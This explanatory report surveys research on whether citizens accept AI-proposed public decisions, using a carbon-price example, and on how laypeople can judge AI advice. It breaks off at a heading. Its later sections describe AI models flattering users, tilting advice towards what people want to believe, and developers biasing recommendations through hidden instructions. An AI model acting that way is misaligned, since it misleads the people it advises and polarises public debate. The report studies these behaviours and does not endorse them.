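The most direct test of the difference between an AI system proposing a decision and making it concerned the European Union's budget. In April 2019, researchers gave 572 members of a German panel of unpaid volunteers a text of about 250 words on how the EU distributes its money. All versions included the same pie chart of the budget and differed only in the closing paragraph, which said that EU politicians made the decision, that an AI system made it alone, or that an AI system suggested it and politicians then passed it. Respondents rated the process and its result on scales from 1 to 5.

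The table shows how much each average rating differs from the one for the version in which politicians decided without AI. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| What respondents rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part and have influence (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process (throughput) | −0.07* | −0.35 |
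| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals (output) | −0.08* | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | +0.03* | −0.35 |

A drop of 0.35 would result if about one respondent in three marked the answer one step lower. Respondents were less willing to accept a budget from an AI acting alone, even though the pie chart was identical. They also thought politicians were more likely than AI to achieve the EU's goals, although the text had told them that AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results. The researchers had expected respondents to rate AI higher on output.

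Acceptance of the decision was about the same when politicians passed an AI's suggestion as when they decided without one. Yet respondents rated this hybrid process 4.2 out of 5 for automation, close to the 4.5 they gave the AI acting alone. They seem to have accepted a process they saw as largely automated, as long as politicians had a part in it. The experiment did not compare politicians who scrutinised the AI's suggestion with politicians who approved it without scrutiny. If the public can't tell these apart, a minister who signs whatever the system recommends could win as much acceptance as one who checks it. Acceptance of hybrid decisions would then be poor evidence that politicians were checking the AI's suggestions.

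Hybrid decision-making did score lower on input than politicians acting without AI, who themselves scored only 1.9 out of 5. Where the differences could be due to chance, there may still be real ones. On the fairness of the process, for instance, the data are compatible with a true loss of about a quarter of a point. The respondents were volunteers interested in the topic, 59 per cent had been through higher education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

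*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three later British studies, which also found that people prefer AI to advise human decision-makers rather than decide by itself. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They thought AI, like human experts, contributes to legitimacy mainly through the results of decisions and less through participation or procedure. The researchers conclude that people are sceptical about AI in government but do not want to exclude it entirely.

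An AI system can be formally limited to advising and still determine the decision, as when a minister signs whatever it recommends. Someone who wants AI to advise but have less influence than experts would object to that arrangement, but a survey with questions only about AI's formal role would count them as accepting it.

The preference for assistance extends beyond politics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, reports that people tend to be more supportive where they see AI as adding to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where they see it as replacing judgement or threatening civil liberties. Only 21 of the publications dealt with public administration, and surveys greatly outnumbered experiments. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, about eight in ten participants wanted AI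 agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if that made the agents slower.

People also accept some kinds of AI help more than others. In Round 9, 30.6 per cent were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 26.6 per cent with it representing those arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would let it attend a meeting in their place. Similarly, 38 per cent thought AI should look for common ground whenever this might be useful, while 13.5 per cent would base new policy or rules on the common ground it found.

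People seem to want AI assistance largely for the information it provides. In the same round, 77.2 per cent said that a personal report from an AI on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. The real increase would probably be smaller, since saying this is easier than taking part. Such a report could also influence the decision. Residents who learn from an AI that a carbon price would cost them $400 a year, but not what the alternatives would cost, may oppose it because of that omission. People who would never let an AI make the decision may still be willing to let it choose what they read about it beforehand.

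### Technical and ideological questions

Haesevoets and colleagues found that people considered AI less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) describes a similar finding from an earlier study by Castelo and colleagues, in which people were especially reluctant to give algorithms tasks they considered subjective, such as selecting clothing or writing a poem. They were more willing to hand over tasks that seemed objective and measurable.

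Pickering and colleagues asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration, on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). In Britain, average support was 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. In Japan, it was 3.08 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues describe both publics as relatively open to AI in routine administration, but the British average for simple tasks is below the scale's midpoint of 3. Older people were less supportive in both countries, so the Global Dialogues, whose participants were young, may overstate support for AI.

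Complex tasks aren't always ideological. Timetabling a country's trains is complex but rarely affects how people vote, while banning fox hunting is a simple proposal that people strongly disagree about. The survey didn't define "complex", so some respondents may have pictured difficult calculations and others difficult choices about people. Its results therefore can't separate doubts about AI's ability from objections to its making value judgements.

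The Round 9 questions separated applying rules from making them. A third of participants would prefer a quick answer from an AI applying existing rules over a longer meeting in person. Most said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. A judge who sentences someone is also applying rules, so the distinction can't fully explain these answers. The stakes for the person affected presumably matter too.

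The subject made less difference when the AI would only assist. The project asked whether people would want help from an AI or from a human in several kinds of civic decision:

| Kind of decision | Prefer AI assistance | Prefer human assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
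| Online content rules | 40.9% | 22.2% |

AI assistance was least popular for rules on what people may post online, which are probably the most ideological item in the table. Even there, participants chose it almost twice as often as human assistance. People who oppose AI on ideological questions may therefore mostly object to letting it make the decisions.

Many policies can be presented as either technical or ideological. An interest rate sounds technical, but raising it hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings. The carbon price likewise combines forecasts with a judgement about how much weight to give future people. A minister who presents it as an optimisation problem will probably meet less resistance to the AI's involvement than one who presents the same price as a choice between generations. Polls on AI in general can't show how people would react to a particular tax,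 so experiments with specific proposals, on wind power and redistribution for example, are more informative.

### What people already think of AI

Even specific questions about AI may mostly measure people's existing attitudes toward it. Pickering and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people do not necessarily reject AI more strongly for complex tasks than for simple ones, and infer that broad feelings about AI may shape their answers about each use.

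Their own data give this some support. Age, sex, education, trust, attitude to risk and political leaning together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in British support for AI in simple tasks. Adding three general attitudes to AI (fear of it, belief in its benefits and confidence in knowing how it can help) raised this to 39 per cent. Belief in its benefits mattered most. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether AI has many beneficial applications. Two Britons who were two points apart on that scale but otherwise alike would differ by about 0.7 in their predicted support, which is more than the average gap of about 0.5 between simple and complex tasks. However, the finding is a correlation, and saying that AI is beneficial is close to saying that one would support its use.

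Hemesath and Tepe tested whether such attitudes also lead to motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in a way that protects existing beliefs. In an invented example, clerks in a parking office trial made 40 errors in 400 permits and an AI made 15 errors in 100. The clerks did better, with an error rate of 10 per cent compared with the AI's 15 per cent. An enthusiast for AI may notice that 15 is less than 40 and stop there, while a sceptic has a motive to work out the percentages. If the results were reversed, the sceptic would have the motive to stop early.

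In two preregistered online experiments, Hemesath and Tepe examined how Germans judged the performance of AI in three tasks: allocating parking permits, approving self-driving cars as safe, and predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. People's feelings about AI led to substantial motivated reasoning in all three tasks, even though the tasks differ greatly in difficulty and stakes. People's views on how much the state should regulate AI had an effect only in some cases.

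If the same holds for tax policy, publishing good test results for an AI system will not persuade everyone equally. Experience and information can change attitudes to AI, but people's existing attitudes affect how they interpret the information. This also makes it harder to tell why 65.8 per cent said they would never let an AI decide the rules, even if it were more accurate. Some may object in principle, while others may have answered that way because they did not believe the AI would be more accurate, despite being told to suppose it.

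Party politics has mattered less so far. In Britain, people on the right were slightly more supportive of AI in administration, while the pattern in Japan was weaker. Hemesath and Tepe note that in earlier research, people's political position explained little of their views on regulating AI, but far more of their views on subjects such as welfare. One explanation they consider is that politicians had not debated AI regulation enough for voters to take cues from their parties. If one party leader adopted an AI-proposed carbon price and another campaigned against it, voters could have those cues within days.

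## Would people accept large economic or environmental changes that an AI recommended?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, note that few studies compare political decisions people make alone with those an AI helps them make. Their own experiment, on where to build wind farms, comes closest to a test. Other evidence comes from games in which people divide small sums of money, and from much more extensive research on why people support or oppose costly climate policies, whoever proposes them.

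### Choosing sites for wind farms

A German law passed in 2022 requires 2 per cent of the country's land to host wind turbines by 2032, about four times the share when it passed. In surveys cited by Lünich and colleagues, 81 per cent of Germans wanted faster expansion after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and half accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Lawsuits from residents and environmental groups can stall projects for years. German researchers have begun testing AI systems that rank possible sites by technical, ecological, economic and social criteria.

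In July and August 2022, 1,205 members of an online panel, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education, read a text of about 250 words on how a region picks sites for wind power. In half the versions, an AI proposed the sites, using data that included how well residents accepted wind power. In the other half, a citizens' council proposed them after a discussion. The regional authority had to approve the sites in both cases. Respondents then rated the procedure and the decision on scales from 1 to 5.

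The table shows how far the citizens' council was ahead of the AI. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| What respondents rated | Council's lead over the AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part and have influence (input) | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process (throughput) | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
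| Likelihood of achieving the goals (output) | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

Respondents thought that people like them had a little more influence when a citizens' council proposed the sites. Who proposed the sites explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in these ratings. The other three differences could be due to chance, although true acceptance might be as much as 0.17 points higher for the council.

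Acceptance was much more strongly associated with attitudes to wind power than with whether the AI or the council proposed the sites (0.63 versus 0.02 on a standardised scale). Respondents who were one point more favourable to wind power rated their acceptance of the decision almost 0.9 points higher. Trust in AI made more difference when the AI proposed the sites than when the council did. The average effect of the proposer may therefore be small partly because some people liked the AI's involvement and others disliked it.

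The experiment can't isolate the effect of AI, because the two versions also differed in how citizens took part. German authorities do not routinely use citizens' councils to choose sites, so the human version was more participatory than normal practice. For example, if officials working alone would have scored 2.8 for citizens' influence and a council scores 3.0, an AI that scored 2.8 would fall below the council but match normal practice. The result for acceptance is just as ambiguous, since people may have credited the AI with competence and marked it down for the missing council. To separate these effects, researchers would need four versions, one for each combination of AI or no AI and council or no council.

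The human version in the earlier German experiment on the EU budget had no citizens' council, yet participants still rated citizens' influence lower when politicians passed an AI's suggestion. This makes it somewhat less likely that the council explains the whole gap over wind farms.

Respondents also saw less difference between the two procedures than the researchers intended. When asked how large a part technical applications played, they rated the AI version about 3.6 out of 5 and the citizens' council about 3.2. Some may have skimmed the text, and others may have assumed that a council would use computers too. If many readers barely noticed the AI, that would help explain why its involvement did not measurably reduce acceptance.

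Half the texts presented energy supply as a matter of national security, quoting the economics minister, Robert Habeck, on the use of energy as a weapon. Fear might have made people more willing to rely on a technical system, or more eager to have an identifiable person take responsibility. The researchers detected neither effect. Even respondents who had not read the quotation rated security as fairly important to the decision. The war was already prominent in public debate, so those who read the quotation may have learned little from it.

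### Letting an algorithm divide money

People have sometimes preferred an algorithm to a human for dividing money. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, recruited 212 people, nearly all students, from a pool at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. They then chose, in pairs, whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute their earnings.

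The human decision-maker was a stranger with nothing to gain, told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people in Britain and Germany whom the researchers had asked what would be fair. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 per cent of those people left the tokens where they were and 22 per cent split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with probabilities of 76 and 22 per cent.

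Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected people to choose it for its impartiality, so in one version they let everyone see which of two paintings the others preferred, because even such a trivial difference can lead people to favour their own group. This did not change how often participants chose the algorithm.

Participants rated human decisions slightly higher than the AI's, by about a quarter of a point on seven-point scales for both fairness and satisfaction, after the researchers adjusted for how each decision affected participants' tokens. In another version of the analysis, the difference in fairness was only 0.12 points, which could be chance. The article appeared in Public Choice (2025), and the journal has also published a correction to it.

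Decisions that followed no recognisable principle had a much larger effect, lowering fairness ratings by about 1.4 points whoever had made them. One such decision would be to let the winner of the coin toss keep everything but split what someone had earned by effort. Participants were more tolerant of decisions that differed from their own idea of fairness but applied some principle consistently. The algorithm handled each kind of token separately, so 13 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3 per cent of those made by humans.

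Voters would face a different choice from the participants, who knew that the algorithm drew on the views of several hundred people and that the alternative was one stranger who might have odd opinions. Preferring the larger group is sensible and may have little to do with AI. A language model's recommendation of a carbon price is not based on a survey of what taxpayers think is fair. Participants who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, although the researchers could not explain this by the tokens those participants stood to lose.

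An earlier project at Google DeepMind trained an AI to design a sharing rule that people would vote for. In the game that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used, four players receive coins in each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among them. In an invented round, a rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and three poorer players each put in both of their 2 coins, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it like this:

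| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Each player's own contribution, plus its growth | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Shares according to the fraction of their coins players put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The AI's rule resembled sharing by the fraction of their coins that players contributed, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half. People played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use in a further game for money. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against returning each player's own contribution, and 54.5 per cent against sharing by the fraction contributed. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the last of these.

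The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, instead of players who imitated real people. When players started out unequal, its rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. In a vote between the two AI-designed rules, 57 per cent of real players chose the original AI's rule. An AI that plans a carbon price could make the same mistake if its model of taxpayers is too simple.

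*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) describes the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning and objects to calling it "democratic". The objection is fair, since players could only vote between rules that others had designed, not propose or amend them. Players had also lived under both rules before they voted, whereas a country cannot spend ten years under each of two carbon prices and then go back to choose. Because the vote compared the rules, not who designed them, it can't show whether people would reject a good rule on learning that an AI had designed it.

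In a follow-up study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings. The AI handed out resources from a common pool, and players decided how much to give back so that the pool could grow again. In the first experiment, players earned about 150 per cent more under the AI than under the best of three standard rules, and their earnings were more equal.

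The researchers then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule to imitate it. When the pool is nearly full, everyone gets a similar share, and when it is low, most goes to the players who gave back the most. The rule earned players about as much as the AI did, though a retrained AI later did slightly better. Players nevertheless found the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played under it again.

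The researchers deliberately explained how the simpler rule worked but told players only that the AI aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. The simpler rule also produced more equal earnings, so players may have liked the explanation, the equality or the rule itself. People could turn most of what the AI had found into a rule that fits in a paragraph, which is encouraging for a finance ministry because citizens could then debate the rule.

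*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews these votes alongside attempts to design larger policies in simulation. In one, researchers used the AI Economist, the simulated tax planner, to look for pandemic restrictions that would limit deaths without eliminating too many jobs. Tacchetti and colleagues caution that the reliability of such results depends on the quality of the economic model and its fit to real data. No citizens voted on the restrictions, so the simulation can't show whether the public would have accepted them.

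### Why people support or oppose costly reforms

The games involved a few pounds or euros and no political parties, so research on real climate policies gives a better idea of what people object to. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. In every country, around three-quarters or more agreed that climate change was an important problem, but they disagreed about what to do.

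Three beliefs strongly predicted whether someone supported a particular policy: whether it would reduce emissions, how it would affect poorer households, and how it would affect their own household. Concern about climate change and knowledge of its causes were not significant predictors. Opposition was stronger among people who relied on cars and had little public transport, but age, income, education and politics were poor predictors of a person's views.

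The researchers also showed some respondents short videos. A video about the effects of climate change in the viewer's country made people more willing to donate to a campaign against deforestation or sign a petition, but barely changed their views on policy. A video explaining how three policies worked, including a carbon tax with cash payments, increased support for them. People had doubts about the policies' likely effects on emissions and on different income groups, and this video covered both.

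Convincing people that they will gain money from a policy can be hard. After the yellow-vest protests in France, which began over fuel taxes, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be shared equally among all adults. Most of those who would have gained did not believe it, even when the researchers gave them an estimate for their own household. Opponents of the tax tended to dismiss favorable information about it.

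Canada and Switzerland had already introduced rebates, and people there could in principle check how much they had received. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, a study by Mildenberger and others found that people in both countries underestimated the payments. Telling them the true amount barely changed support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger's group concluded that attitudes to the tax depended mostly on party identity.

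These findings do not necessarily conflict with the video's success. The video explained a policy that many viewers had probably never considered in detail, while Canadian voters were judging a tax that their parties had fought over for years. If that explains the difference, a government has the best chance of persuading people before the policy becomes a party issue, which may happen quickly.

Expert agreement may not do much to persuade people to accept such changes either. In 2013, the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared Americans' answers to policy questions with those of a panel of prominent economists. The two groups differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where the economists agreed most with each other. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference to their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that the public doubted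 the assumptions behind the economists' answers. For example, an economist may favour a carbon price assuming that the government will return the money, which a voter may doubt.

### Compensating the losers

A government can change who loses from a carbon price by changing how it uses the revenue. In an invented village of ten people, as in the earlier example, seven emit 5 tonnes each and three emit 15. At $100 a tonne, the charge raises $8,000. Five residents are poor, and one of them is a high emitter because she drives a long way to work and has no bus.

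| Use of the revenue | Poor, 5 tonnes (4 people) | Poor driver, 15 tonnes (1 person) | Better off, 5 tonnes (3 people) | Better off, 15 tonnes (2 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +$300 | −$700 | +$300 | −$700 |
| Equal shares after fully compensating the driver | +$222 | $0 | +$222 | −$778 |
| Everything to the poor half | +$1,100 | +$100 | −$500 | −$1,500 |

Compensating the driver costs each of her neighbours $78, and the seven who gained before still gain. The supplement should depend on where she lives rather than on how much petrol she buys, because otherwise she has no reason to buy less. Giving everything to the poor half helps them more, but only five people gain instead of seven. This makes the policy fairer to the poor at the expense of three low emitters, who have done nothing the charge was meant to discourage.

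Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that people in several countries preferred payments to the poorest over equal payments to everyone. A German study they cite found the opposite, and also found that green investment was more popular than either kind of payment. Spending the revenue on green investment would leave all ten villagers with less money at first, so people who prefer it must care about more than their own finances. Perhaps they find it easier to believe that a new railway will cut emissions than that a higher petrol price will.

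An AI could compare thousands of such schemes, including ones no official would have thought of. It might find a supplement that protects nearly all poor drivers at little cost to anyone else. But a scheme with many special cases is harder to justify with a single principle, and Chugunova and Luhan's participants reacted badly to decisions that seemed to follow no principle. The government would have to explain why the driver receives a supplement while her neighbour with an old oil boiler does not.

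### What difference an AI's authorship would make

We can only infer from this evidence how people would react if they learned that an AI had proposed the $100 charge with equal dividends.

The most determined opponents would probably be people who lose money and can't easily change their habits, such as the driver. She objects to paying $700, and she would object just as much if a minister had written the policy. In the wind-farm experiment, too, people's acceptance had far more to do with their views of wind power than with the proposer. An AI's involvement could still give the driver another reason to object, because she may doubt that the system knew or cared about the missing bus.

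Many people who would gain from the change might also resist it because they don't expect to gain. An AI could send every household a personal estimate, but the French researchers gave people estimates and most did not believe them. This may be partly because people doubt that the government will keep paying the dividend. An AI's recommendation can't remove that doubt, since the next parliament could keep the tax and spend the money on something else. Regular payments that people see in their bank accounts might reassure them more, although the experience of Canada and Switzerland is not encouraging.

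The American experiment on interest rates suggests that people might be less inclined to suspect ministers of designing the tax to reward their own voters if an AI had written it. Chugunova and Luhan's results make this benefit seem less likely, because their participants were no keener on the algorithm when a human decision-maker could be biased.

The German experiments give little sign that an AI's reputation for handling data strengthens people's belief that a policy would cut emissions, either for wind farms or for the EU budget. The AI's involvement would be more likely to make residents feel that nobody had asked for their views, though neither experiment detected a loss of acceptance when politicians or officials approved the AI's proposal.

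These effects could be larger in real politics. The German respondents read a short, neutral text, and no one was campaigning against the AI. An opposition leader could call the charge a "robot tax" and ask who owns the AI, and the attack would be easier if a newspaper had revealed that the government concealed the AI's role.

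## By what signs can a layperson judge advice that they cannot check?

A resident who can't follow the carbon model can still ask whether to trust its source. Philosophers broadly accept that people have to rely on experts, but disagree about how well a layperson can tell which ones to trust. They have mainly discussed human experts, such as doctors, physicists and witnesses in court, and several of the signs they recommend work less well for language models.

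### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it has none of the evidence for it. Suppose a cancer researcher tells her neighbour that a drug doesn't work. He hasn't read the trials and might not understand them, but Hardwig thinks his belief is rational if he has good reasons to believe that she has done the necessary research. If beliefs like his were irrational, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be too, because nobody has time to check more than a few. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

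Hardwig concludes that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert can't rationally refuse to accept that person's view on the subject. The layperson may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether the objections are any good. Hardwig allows exceptions where there is reason to think an expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. When experts disagree and a layperson can't tell which expert is best, he advises suspending judgement if possible.

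In Hardwig's account, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose residents trust a minister who trusts a language model, and the model proposed a price of $100 because that figure was common in its training text. Nobody in the chain then has evidence for the price, even if the model cites studies. The residents' trust is better founded if the model reached the figure by running simulations. Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it could justify accepting an expert's forecast of emissions but not an expert's view of how much the interests of people in 2060 should count.

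Hardwig later called trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that laypeople can sometimes find good reasons to trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
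- their past track records

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can apply signs like these to science. Anderson proposed that citizens should judge whether people have relevant expertise, are honest and answer criticism from other researchers, then check whether the trustworthy experts agree. On climate change, she started from Wikipedia and found surveys in which about 97 per cent of actively publishing climate researchers accepted that humans were contributing to warming. A petition against this view claimed 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject.

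Anderson admits that many people who could make such judgements don't. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of participants who favoured equality and collective action considered the author a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 per cent of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent respectively. Participants judged expertise partly by whether they liked the conclusion, and someone who dislikes carbon taxes may judge an AI the same way.

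### Fluent arguments

Goldman doubts that laypeople can often judge an expert's arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the technical premises are true. But they can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can also give them.

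A sign of expertise is useful only if people who know the subject show it more often than people who don't. Language models can immediately answer almost any objection in confident, well-organised prose. If a model gave a fluent answer 99 per cent of the time when it was right and 98 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a fluent answer would hardly change the odds that the model was right.

Anderson's test of whether someone answers criticism has a similar weakness. It identifies dogmatists, who repeat a claim as though nobody had refuted it. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may instead drop a correct claim because someone objects, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for open-mindedness.

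### When two advisers agree

Goldman points out that agreement between experts is weak evidence if they aren't independent. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, even if there are a thousand of them.

Suppose a resident wants to know whether the carbon charge will cut emissions by at least 10 per cent, and thinks yes and no equally likely. She asks two advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and both say yes. If their errors are independent, the probability that both say yes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the answer is yes and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is no, so the odds of yes are 16 to 1. If the second adviser makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the odds are 4 to 1, the same as from one adviser alone.

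Most pairs of advisers will be somewhere in between:

| How often the second adviser is wrong when the first is wrong | Odds that their shared answer is right | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 40% | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 80% | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 100% (fully shared errors) | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Goldman shows that a second opinion helps only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In the 60 per cent row, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, so agreement raises the odds that the first adviser is right from 4:1 to 6:1. Experts can be independent in this way by running separate experiments, or by testing a colleague's reasons against objections the colleague never considered.

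Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

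Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

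These percentages can't be used directly in the table because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong on the same question. Exam questions also differ from policy advice, and the models are more than a year old. But if better models share more errors, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

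Different models can also make the same mistakes because they draw on the same sources. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Andrew Hall reports that he and Sho Miyazaki used 36,300 invented voter profiles to test voting advice from OpenAI, Google and xAI models during a snap election in Japan. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports their conclusion that the sources a model can retrieve may shape its advice as much as its training does. If newspapers block AI systems and political campaigns don't, rival models may all rely on campaign material.

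### Who appraises the AI?

An AI has no degree or professional licence, so citizens would have to rely on the people who test it. The developer knows the system best but wants to sell it, and outside testers may depend on the developer for access or money. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs. Still, a resident who learns that a developer paid for a favourable appraisal of its carbon model should give that appraisal less weight.

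Using another AI as the appraiser brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues studied what happens when one model marks another's answers against its own. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted wrong answers they shared as correct. It also underrated more accurate models. An AI appraiser could therefore approve a flawed carbon model and mark down a better one.

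### Interests and flattery

A human expert on energy may own shares in an oil company. An AI owns nothing, but its developer may profit from particular energy policies and could use training or hidden instructions to make the AI favour them. Citizens can usually find out who owns a model, but not how the owner has influenced its recommendations.

An AI's advice may also lean towards what the person asking wants to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI that is better informed than the person it advises. The AI's objective combines accuracy with how well off that person feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person wants to believe. People who recognise the tilt can correct for the predictable part of it, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

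A simpler, invented example shows why. Suppose a carbon price will eliminate either few jobs or many, with equal probability, and the AI knows which. When advising a supporter of the policy, it says "few" whenever that is true, but also half the time when the truth is "many". A supporter who trusts it completely will be certain that few jobs will be lost when it says "few". One who knows how it behaves will work out that "few" is true only two times in three. She isn't misled, but with an honest adviser she would have known the answer for certain.

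If the AI tilts its advice the other way for opponents of the policy, supporters and opponents who trust it completely can end up with opposite beliefs. In Egorov and Sonin's model, people who underestimate the tilt become more polarised. Better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice. The distortion matters most when someone's political preferences and factual beliefs conflict, such as when a supporter of the carbon price fears it will destroy jobs.

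These results follow from assumptions about the AI's objective and don't measure how any real chatbot behaves. But Egorov and Sonin also show how researchers could measure this by asking a chatbot the same question many times while independently varying the user's stated preferences and beliefs. This can reveal how strongly the answers depend on the facts, even though the researchers can't change the facts.

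There is good evidence that chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. If humans endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. People who discussed a real conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng 2025), participants also rated flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

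In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), participants rated flattering and non-flattering models as equally objective, perhaps because the models flatter in neutral, academic language. When a user admitted having pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, one model replied that this seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Careful reasoning may not protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which even a user who followed the rules of probability perfectly could become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

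Flattery doesn't always entrench people's views, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned participants to discuss a decision with an ordinary AI, with one instructed to flatter more, or with none. Even the ordinary AI framed its advice to favour participants' initial leanings, yet on average it moved their choices away from those leanings. This effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the opposite effect in only one. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so it is unlikely to explain the ten. Perhaps a flattering answer still mentions considerations the person had overlooked.

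An AI system that writes a carbon plan is more likely to flatter the minister who asked for it than the residents, because it can't tailor one published text to all of them. But residents who ask their own chatbots about the plan may each get an answer tilted towards their own politics and mistake it for an independent appraisal.

### Track records

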